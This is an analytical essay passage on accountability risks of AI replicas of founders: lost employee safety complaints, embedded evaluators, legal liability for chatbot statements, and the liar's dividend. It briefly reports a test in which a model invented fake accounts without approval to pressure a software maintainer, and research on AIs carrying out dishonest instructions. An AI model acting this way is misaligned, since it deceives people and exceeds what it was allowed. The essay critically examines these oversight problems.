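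*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers often had to overcome fear of retaliation, social pressure, and doubt that anyone would act on their report, each of which was present in 40–80% of cases. Whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent outsiders over time, and only 13% reported anonymously. The cases leave out everyone who never spoke up, so they can't show what would have persuaded those people. But even for people like these whistleblowers, a replica addresses only part of the problem. It may spare an employee an awkward meeting but also give her more reason to doubt that anyone is listening.

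### A replica that agrees with everyone

David Sandström's phone line at Klarna used a replica built only to hear complaints. He called it a "venting machine" in a webinar held by ElevenLabs, the synthetic-voice company. After the budget cuts, he had told his team that they were probably "quite pissed with me" and offered the line as an alternative to angry messages on Slack. He designed the apologetic voice to stay agreeable, and he wanted staff to call it and "get it out of the system" so that meetings could deal with the future.

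Neither Entrepreneur nor HR Grapevine's *Clone wars* (2026) mentions anyone passing on what the callers said. As far as these accounts go, employees' complaints received only an apology. Klarna, which doesn't develop AI, later built a line on which customers could talk to a replica of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. Mind the Product's *Meet the new AI CEO* (2025) reports that the company transcribed those customers' calls and sent them straight to its product teams.

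The apology may well have made callers feel better. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes an experiment in which more than 1,200 people wrote about something that had made them angry at work, rated their anger from 1 to 7, and then chatted with a bot. Some believed the bot was a human expert.

| What participants thought they were talking to | Average fall in anger, bot sympathised | Average fall in anger, bot did not |
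|---|---|---|
| An AI | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| A human expert | 1.49 | 1.24 |

If anger prompts employees to raise problems, a bot that calms them down may leave those problems unreported and unsolved. The experiment measured people's feelings, not whether they went on to complain, so this is only a concern. It is more serious at an AI developer, where the complaint might be about a safety test.

A replica can lose a warning even if nobody designed it to. Zhang and colleagues classified all 428 of their AI interviewer's turns and found that only 4.9% asked for an example or more detail. Another 27.1% were bare acknowledgements, such as telling people that their remarks were interesting. Sometimes the bot endorsed an opinion that the participant had only begun to explore. Most of the value of a safety report comes from follow-up questions about which test failed, how often, and who else has seen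 it. The interviewer ran on an OpenAI voice model from June 2025 with simple instructions, and the researchers treat their figures as a snapshot of one model. A current system instructed to press for details would probably do better.

The summary that reaches the founder is another weak point. Suppose staff have 1,000 conversations with his replica in a month, and software reduces them to the ten most common concerns. This works for widely shared complaints, such as parking, but fails for safety, because the one engineer who understands a fault may be the only person to mention it. The summary also does damage if it removes urgency, for example by turning "we must not ship this" into "some concerns about timing". *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites a study of 555 occasions on which employees spoke up at work. The organisation acted on 83.1% of the urgent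 ones, compared with an average of 71.1%.

The founder doesn't have to order any of this. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes research in which people gave AI systems tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal instead of spelling out what the machine should do, and the machines carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. A founder who would never tell his deputy to mislead staff about layoffs might happily ask for a "reassuring" replica.

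Defenders can answer that human managers often soften bad news to protect themselves, whereas software can forward a complaint word for word. Tamme and Levin think both sides may be right. In their theory, listening to employees gives a company information and makes the employees feel heard, and AI may improve the first while weakening the second. They have proposed a trial that would follow the performance of about 2,000 consultants at a global firm for three to six months. Some would have no formal way to speak up, some would have surveys and a human coach, and others a weekly conversation with an AI. They haven't reported results, and the AI wouldn't copy anyone's boss. In the meantime, a developer can make its replica forward any safety concern verbatim to a named person, who has to reply to the employee.

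### Uzzi's argument about friction

In their September 2026 Fortune article, Brian Uzzi, who teaches leadership at Northwestern University, and his colleague Julio Ottino accept that much of what slows companies down is waste, such as scheduling, paperwork and approvals. They call this *coordination friction*, and AI can reduce it with little loss. But they want to keep *cognitive friction*, the resistance a leader meets from people who see the evidence differently or remember that the company tried the same thing three years ago.

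Uzzi and Ottino criticize Zuckerberg's "CEO agent", which lets him bypass layers of staff. Each layer added an interpretation, and someone might have challenged the question, whereas the agent gives a single coherent answer. It has also learned from his earlier questions and assumptions, so it may repeat his own view to him more persuasively. Uzzi and Ottino would prefer an AI that looks for evidence against its user's views, which they compare to a sparring partner.

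They rely mainly on a Reuters investigation of Meta's Project OT. The example is vivid but doesn't show that the agent reduced dissent. Meta scaled the project back after internal data raised doubts about the benefits of AI-assisted coding, so some unwelcome facts evidently still reached senior leaders. Kellogg Insight also mentions a classroom experiment Uzzi ran on AI and creativity, but creativity is different from willingness to contradict one's boss.

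Another difficulty with the argument is that the layers that might have challenged Zuckerberg could also have kept bad news from him. The two men partly concede this when they write that information gets more filtered the higher a leader rises. An agent that reads engineers' reports directly might bring him more disagreement than his vice presidents do, provided he asks for it.

Their reasoning applies at least as well to a replica of the founder, because employees can argue with it at length without him hearing any of their objections. It would be hard to make the replica a sparring partner, because a replica that argued against the founder's views would be a poor copy of him unless he argues against them himself.

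A company could add some friction on purpose. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* reports researcher Renée Richardson Gosline's view that people fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may be wrong, and that small obstacles can prompt them to think. Liu's *Why making AI too easy to use is a risk for business* similarly recommends that companies require human input where people might otherwise stop thinking. A replica could ask an employee to write down her own recommendation before it offers the founder's likely view. She would then notice when the two differed, and the log would contain an opinion the founder hadn't influenced.

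### Remarks that pass for approval

An engineer who asks a replica what the founder thinks may treat the answer as permission. A developer can prevent this for releases by accepting approval only from certain people's accounts, but most decisions at work never go through an approval system. For example, an engineer doesn't need formal approval to skip rerunning a noisy test, and may do so if the replica says that reruns rarely change anything. Hu and colleagues write that a clone amplifies the manager's own authority, whereas other workplace software only imposes impersonal rules.

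A person can also keep asking. Suppose the replica wrongly approves of an idea in one answer out of ten, and an engineer rephrases her question until she likes the reply. If the answers are independent, the chance that she gets at least one yes in five attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

She may sincerely think she explained it badly the first time. The real founder would remember the earlier conversations and lose patience, which would usefully discourage her from trying again.

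It is unclear whether people check an AI's work less carefully when it has a name and a job. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, some that a colleague called Alex had, and some that the author was "Alex-3", an AI member of the team. Overall, the stated author made no significant difference. But among managers whose companies already had AI employees, those who thought Alex-3 was the author checked the work 16% less intensively than those who thought it came from an unnamed tool. They also relied more on extra reviews by other people and put more of the responsibility on the AI.

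The difference appears in only one subgroup, so it may be due to chance, and Alex-3 was not a replica of a real person. If the difference is real, it is bad news for AI developers, which are more likely than most companies to treat AI agents as staff. At one firm with an agent named Kevin, a manager told the researchers that people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" An employee working with a founder's replica could blame either the software or the founder for her own decision.

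Replicas have one clear advantage here because their conversations are logged. The founder might also say something careless in a corridor, but nobody would write it down. If he finds that his replica has told someone to skip a test, the company can search the log for everyone who got similar advice and correct it the same day. That is very useful, as long as somebody reads the log before the release.

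### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators embedded in a developer also depend on the candour of its staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

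An evaluator can read documents from anywhere, but being inside the company also lets her talk to people. She would lose much of that benefit if replicas answered for them. Suppose she asks two engineers separately why their team dropped a test. One calls the test unreliable, and the other says there was no time to run it. She can use the disagreement to decide where to look next. A replica of the team's leader would probably give her a fluent version of the reason in the written record every time she asked.

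An evaluator who questions a replica instead of the engineer would lose what people volunteer, such as a suggestion that she talk to someone who has left the team. An engineer who lies to her risks his reputation, but the company can blame a replica's false answer on a bug. It could also change the replica's instructions between her visits. No AI developer appears to have done this, but a busy founder might think it a reasonable way to save his staff's time. An access agreement could rule it out by giving evaluators the right to question the person and stating that a replica's answers don't count as that person's. Evaluators might still find the replica useful for finding documents, if it cites its sources.

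Evaluators are well placed to test whether an internal replica fails to pass on bad news. They could have volunteers report invented safety problems to it, without telling the people who run it, and see which reports reach someone who can act. If the replica fails to pass on one report in ten, 30 such tests would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one failure. Reading the log of real conversations would reveal more, but staff would have to know in advance that outsiders might see what they had said.

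They also need to know which accounts belong to whom. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, during a test, a model had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The model invented those identities without approval, so a ban on replicas wouldn't have prevented the incident. But people used to getting messages from software under a human name may be slower to question an invented account. A developer that uses replicas should therefore keep a list of every account an AI may use, open to staff and evaluators, so that anyone can look up a name they don't recognise.

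## Who answers for what a replica tells the public

Embedded evaluators can ask a developer for documents and talk to its engineers, but customers, investors and reporters depend mostly on what the company chooses to tell them. A public replica of the founder could answer thousands of them every day. It might promise a customer a fixed price, assure a reporter that a model is safe, and give an investor a sales forecast for next year. Whether they can hold anyone to those answers depends on the kind of statement and on what the company led them to expect.

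### A promise about prices

An AI developer puts an official replica of its founder on its sales page. The owner of a small translation business asks the replica whether the price of the company's model will go up. The replica says it will stay the same for two years. She builds her service on the model, and six months later the price doubles.

The company must keep a promise that it gave the replica permission to make, but it had instructed the replica never to discuss future prices. The owner can still appeal to *apparent authority*, which holds a company to the acts of a representative whom it let others reasonably believe it had authorised. American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of American case law that courts often follow, requires her belief to be reasonable and "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the company's own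 words or conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, divides the test into steps:

1. The company's words or actions made her believe that the replica represented it.
2. She relied on this and lost by it.
3. Her reliance was reasonable.

If she proves all three, the company is in the same position as if it had approved the promise in advance. Its private instruction about prices is no defence, because she couldn't see it. But apparent authority can't arise solely from what the representative does, so the replica's own claim to speak for the company wouldn't be enough. For the same reason, a developer normally isn't liable for a replica that an outsider made. The developer could be liable if it knew people were relying on the replica and took no reasonable steps to warn them.

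A label mainly affects whether her reliance was reasonable.

| | No label | Labelled as an AI | Labelled, with a clear notice that it can't agree prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company create her belief? | Yes, by presenting the replica as the founder | Probably, by putting an official replica on its sales page | Hardly |
| Was it reasonable to rely on the promise? | Usually, since a founder can normally set prices | Perhaps, if the promise was modest | Probably not |

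The owner can know she is talking to software and still reasonably think the company lets it quote prices. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) warns that anything a company does to present a chatbot as an official channel makes it more likely that the chatbot can bind the company. Giving the chatbot the founder's face surely does this. The size of the promise matters too. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer-service chatbot that gave a customer an 80% discount. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide whether the customer should have doubted the offer.

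The owner's lawyer would face the technical objection that an agent in law has to be a person. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a machine or computer program can't be an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the apparent consensus, though it cites scholars who disagree. The objection probably affects the legal reasoning more than the outcome, since a court can treat the replica as a tool through which the company itself speaks. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

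It may also be unclear whose promise it was. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that people dealing with an agent need to know whom it represents, and that computer scientists have neglected this. A replica of Elon Musk could be speaking for him, for SpaceX or for Tesla. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that other people's software can check, so that nobody has to judge authority by appearances. With such a credential, the translation business could have found out before signing up that the replica had no authority over prices.

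### Chatbots in court

The best-known ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), didn't rely on apparent authority. In this Canadian small-claims case, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

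The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that the airline owed its customer reasonable care but carelessly gave false information, and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and didn't see why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. A small-claims decision carries little weight as precedent, and Air Canada defended itself badly, but the reasoning would apply equally to a developer's website. Someone who revealed a trade secret because Dara Ladjevardian's bot had wrongly called the chat private could make a similar argument, if she could prove a loss.

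A German case concerned a chatbot's claims about the people who run the company. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, after its chatbot falsely told a questioner that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the texts supplied to it contained no such error. The court replied that the company had shown it had enough control by quickly adding an instruction and a filter after the complaint. It also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes, reasoning that many people trust a machine more than a human.

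The court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further breach, or detention of the directors if the company didn't pay. It left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

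In December 2025, a Chinese court ruled against a user named Liang, who had sued an AI developer for 9,999 yuan. The company's chatbot had given him the wrong location for a university campus. Li's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (2026) reports that when Liang objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court didn't regard the chatbot as the company's agent or messenger and held that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on the promise. The court also counted the company's prominent AI notices in its favour.

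These rulings differ partly because Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about an unrelated university, whereas the Canadian and German chatbots gave false information about their own companies. A founder's replica that discusses his company's products is more like those company chatbots. Still, the Hangzhou ruling suggests that a label can protect the company as well as the listener. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds no comparable American decision as of June 2026, but notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

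Claims about safety are harder to pursue. If a replica wrongly tells a hospital that a model passed every safety test, the hospital can add up what it lost by buying the model. A voter who reads the same answer and stops worrying has no loss that a court can measure. Consumer law can help, since the German association didn't have to find an injured patient. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. The act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Good faith is hard to define for a sentence that no person wrote, so a court might have to ask how carefully the company had tested the replica.

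### When the shares are traded

Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), an American listed company that gives important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must also make it public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, and promptly if it was accidental.

A fund manager might ask a public replica of the founder when the next model is coming out. If the replica can search internal memos, it might answer that the model is three months late. The company would have to publish the news within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure, or by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange if that was later. Because the period starts only when an official finds out, the deadline gives the company little reason to read the log of the replica's answers, and one answer among 1,000 a day might go unnoticed.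 Restricting a public replica to published material would avoid most of the problem.

A replica's false statements are hard to fit under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, which applies to materially misleading statements made with intent or, in most courts, recklessness. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. That test is easy to apply to a speech the chief executive approved, but when a replica invents a sales figure in reply to a question, the company can argue that nobody chose the words or knew they were false. An investor could reply that a company is reckless if it knows its replica's error rate and lets the replica talk about sales anyway. No court seems to have settled this.

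Forecasts get more protection, since everybody knows they can turn out wrong. American law generally protects a company from private lawsuits over a spoken forecast only if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false, or if the speaker identified it as a forecast, warned that results may differ, and pointed to a document describing the risks. Someone usually reads out this warning at the start of an earnings call, but a replica would have to repeat it to each person it gave a forecast to.

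The avatars that presented results at Klarna and Zoom in May 2025 avoided nearly all of these questions by reading from scripts, which lawyers could check word for word beforehand. Klarna, which doesn't develop AI, didn't list its shares in New York until four months later. Zoom's shares were already trading, but Eric Yuan took the analysts' questions himself.

In 2018, after Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, he and the company each paid $20 million to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Tesla also agreed to have his market-moving posts checked in advance. A regulator that thinks a founder's own tweets need a lawyer's approval will probably worry about a replica whose live answers nobody can check beforehand.

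### Deniability in both directions

The rulings in Canada and Germany make companies answer for false statements, but they offer no remedy when a company disowns a true one. Suppose a replica with access to internal memos tells a reporter that the company skipped a safety test, and the company blames a software error. The excuse is plausible because replicas do make errors, and nobody outside the company can check the memo. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals typically try to escape liability by arguing that the agent never represented them or that it exceeded its authority. The company could use either argument without saying whether the test took place.

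A founder can also dismiss a real recording as synthetic. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend*. Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in 2023, in a lawsuit over a driver's death. The family cited a 2016 interview in which Musk claimed that some Teslas could already drive themselves more safely than a person. The lawyers said they couldn't confirm that the recording was genuine, because Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours.

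In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work on the public. In five experiments, 15,287 American adults read or watched a report of an offensive or embarrassing remark that one of four real politicians had made. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely called the report fake. The politician stressed in some denials that nobody can tell what is true any more, and blamed political opponents in others. The table gives the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations (SD). Political psychologists call 0.2 SD a medium effect.

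| How people saw the scandal | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 SD |

In the first experiment, the denials cut the share of readers who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. But false claims of fakery failed against video in three out of four tests. They did not beat a plain denial by a statistically reliable margin, though they beat an apology by 0.10 SD. Earlier experiments found no clear change in belief, but in the last one, which used a clearer question, 44% of readers believed that a silent politician had really made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% after a denial. The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence.

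Video may have become easier to deny since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German online study real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. The politician supposedly either apologised for being drunk or called the video a deepfake. Politicians who claimed a deepfake got leadership ratings of 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, against 2.97 and 3.01 for those who apologised. Participants were also more inclined to think the footage was manipulated when the politician called it a deepfake.

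That is a large difference, but part of it may come from the apology, which confirmed the wrongdoing. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show how much the lie helped on its own. Most participants were students, and they didn't know the politicians.

Neither study involved a company founder, but the results for text are still worrying because most evidence of what a replica told someone will be a transcript or a screenshot. A denial may also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns war-crimes trials, argues that a claim of fakery can have procedural value even if the judges reject it. A founder could similarly gain time by denying a recording that reporters then spend a week authenticating.

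### Who has to turn up

American law already requires the chief executive of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report, and SEC rules don't let anyone else sign, even with a power of attorney. An avatar could read out Zoom's results, but Eric Yuan, the company's chief executive, still had to sign the certification himself.

In other settings the law usually requires a person to answer, though not always the founder. A company that has to testify in an American civil case chooses who speaks for it, but it must name human beings, who answer under oath. Judges often excuse top executives if somebody more junior knows the facts. Congress can subpoena a founder and seek his prosecution if he stays away. Foreign legislatures have less power over an American who stays in the United States. When Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before parliamentarians from nine countries in London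 in 2018, they questioned a Facebook vice-president instead.

A few public bodies have had to decide whether to listen to a synthetic speaker. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose illness had damaged her speech, was present in the House of Representatives as a clone of her voice delivered her own words. In 2025 an Arizona judge sentencing a man's killer allowed the victim's family to play a video in which a replica of him read a statement written by his sister. But when Jerome Dewald, who had no lawyer, played a New York appeals court a video of a synthetic man arguing his case that year, one of the judges had it stopped within seconds. The judges hadn't known that the speaker wasn't real, and Dewald had to argue for himself.

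None of these speakers took questions. No legislature or regulator appears to have let a replica answer in place of a developer's founder. A replica's oath would mean little, because a court can't punish software for perjury.

Journalists can't compel anyone to appear, but they can refuse to treat a replica's answer as the founder's. The Axios reporter who caught an error by Ladjevardian's bot did so by asking Ladjevardian himself. Reporters couldn't make that check if a founder always sent his replica.

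### A public log

Defenders can reply that founders are not very accountable now. They choose their interviewers, rehearse, and may give a few dozen interviews a year. A public replica could take 1,000 questions a day from anyone. If the company published every answer, readers could search for contradictions and compare what the replica told investors with what it told customers.

Chat records have exposed an executive before. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* reports that a Delaware court ruled against Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, on 16 March 2026 in a dispute over a $500 million acquisition. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) explains that the chief executive's ChatGPT sessions helped convince the court that his stated reasons for firing a subsidiary's leaders were a pretext. Those sessions contained his own requests,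 whereas a replica's log would contain sentences that software wrote for the person it simulates. The log would therefore be evidence of that person's views only if they accepted it as such.

The founder would therefore have to commit himself in advance. He could agree that any promise, safety claim or forecast in the log counts as his own unless he publicly corrects it within, say, seven days. The correction should appear beside the original answer. This would stop the company from calling an awkward answer a software error a year later. If the founder can't keep up with reading the log, the replica is making more commitments than he can vouch for, and the company should narrow the topics the replica may discuss.

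The log would also have to be complete. The company could give each user a signed receipt with a number, so that anyone whose conversation was missing could prove it. Suppose it secretly left out ten of each day's 1,000 conversations, and one user in twenty checked. The chance that at least one of the 70 people affected in a week would notice is

$$1 - 0.95^{70} \approx 0.97$$

An outside body should hold a copy of the published log so that any later changes can be detected. Each entry should record the model version, instructions and documents the replica used, or readers won't be able to tell a change in the founder's views from a change in his software. The company should tell users before they start that their questions will be published, and it should remove their names. Publishing the log wouldn't necessarily satisfy Regulation FD. The SEC accepts social media as a channel for company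 news if investors know where to look, but they could easily miss a product delay mentioned in one answer out of 1,000.

Signing the founder's genuine statements could have an awkward side effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation about how likely an unsigned recording is to be real, and points out that once most genuine recordings are signed, a missing signature becomes suspicious. Suppose 80% of the damaging recordings of a founder are real, and nobody signs anything. A new one then has an 80% chance of being real. If the company starts signing 90% of the real ones, and forgers can't copy the signature, the chance that an unsigned recording is real falls to

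$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 0.29$$

The founder can no longer disown a recording that the company has signed. But the company will never sign a secret recording that an employee leaks, so he could dismiss that one more easily than before, even though it may matter more than anything he agreed to publish.

A log also can't replace follow-up questions to someone who knows things that aren't in the archive. If a reader finds that the replica has given two accounts of a safety test, asking it a third time may only produce another account. The founder could hold a public session every few months where reporters and outside researchers choose log entries and he answers for them himself.
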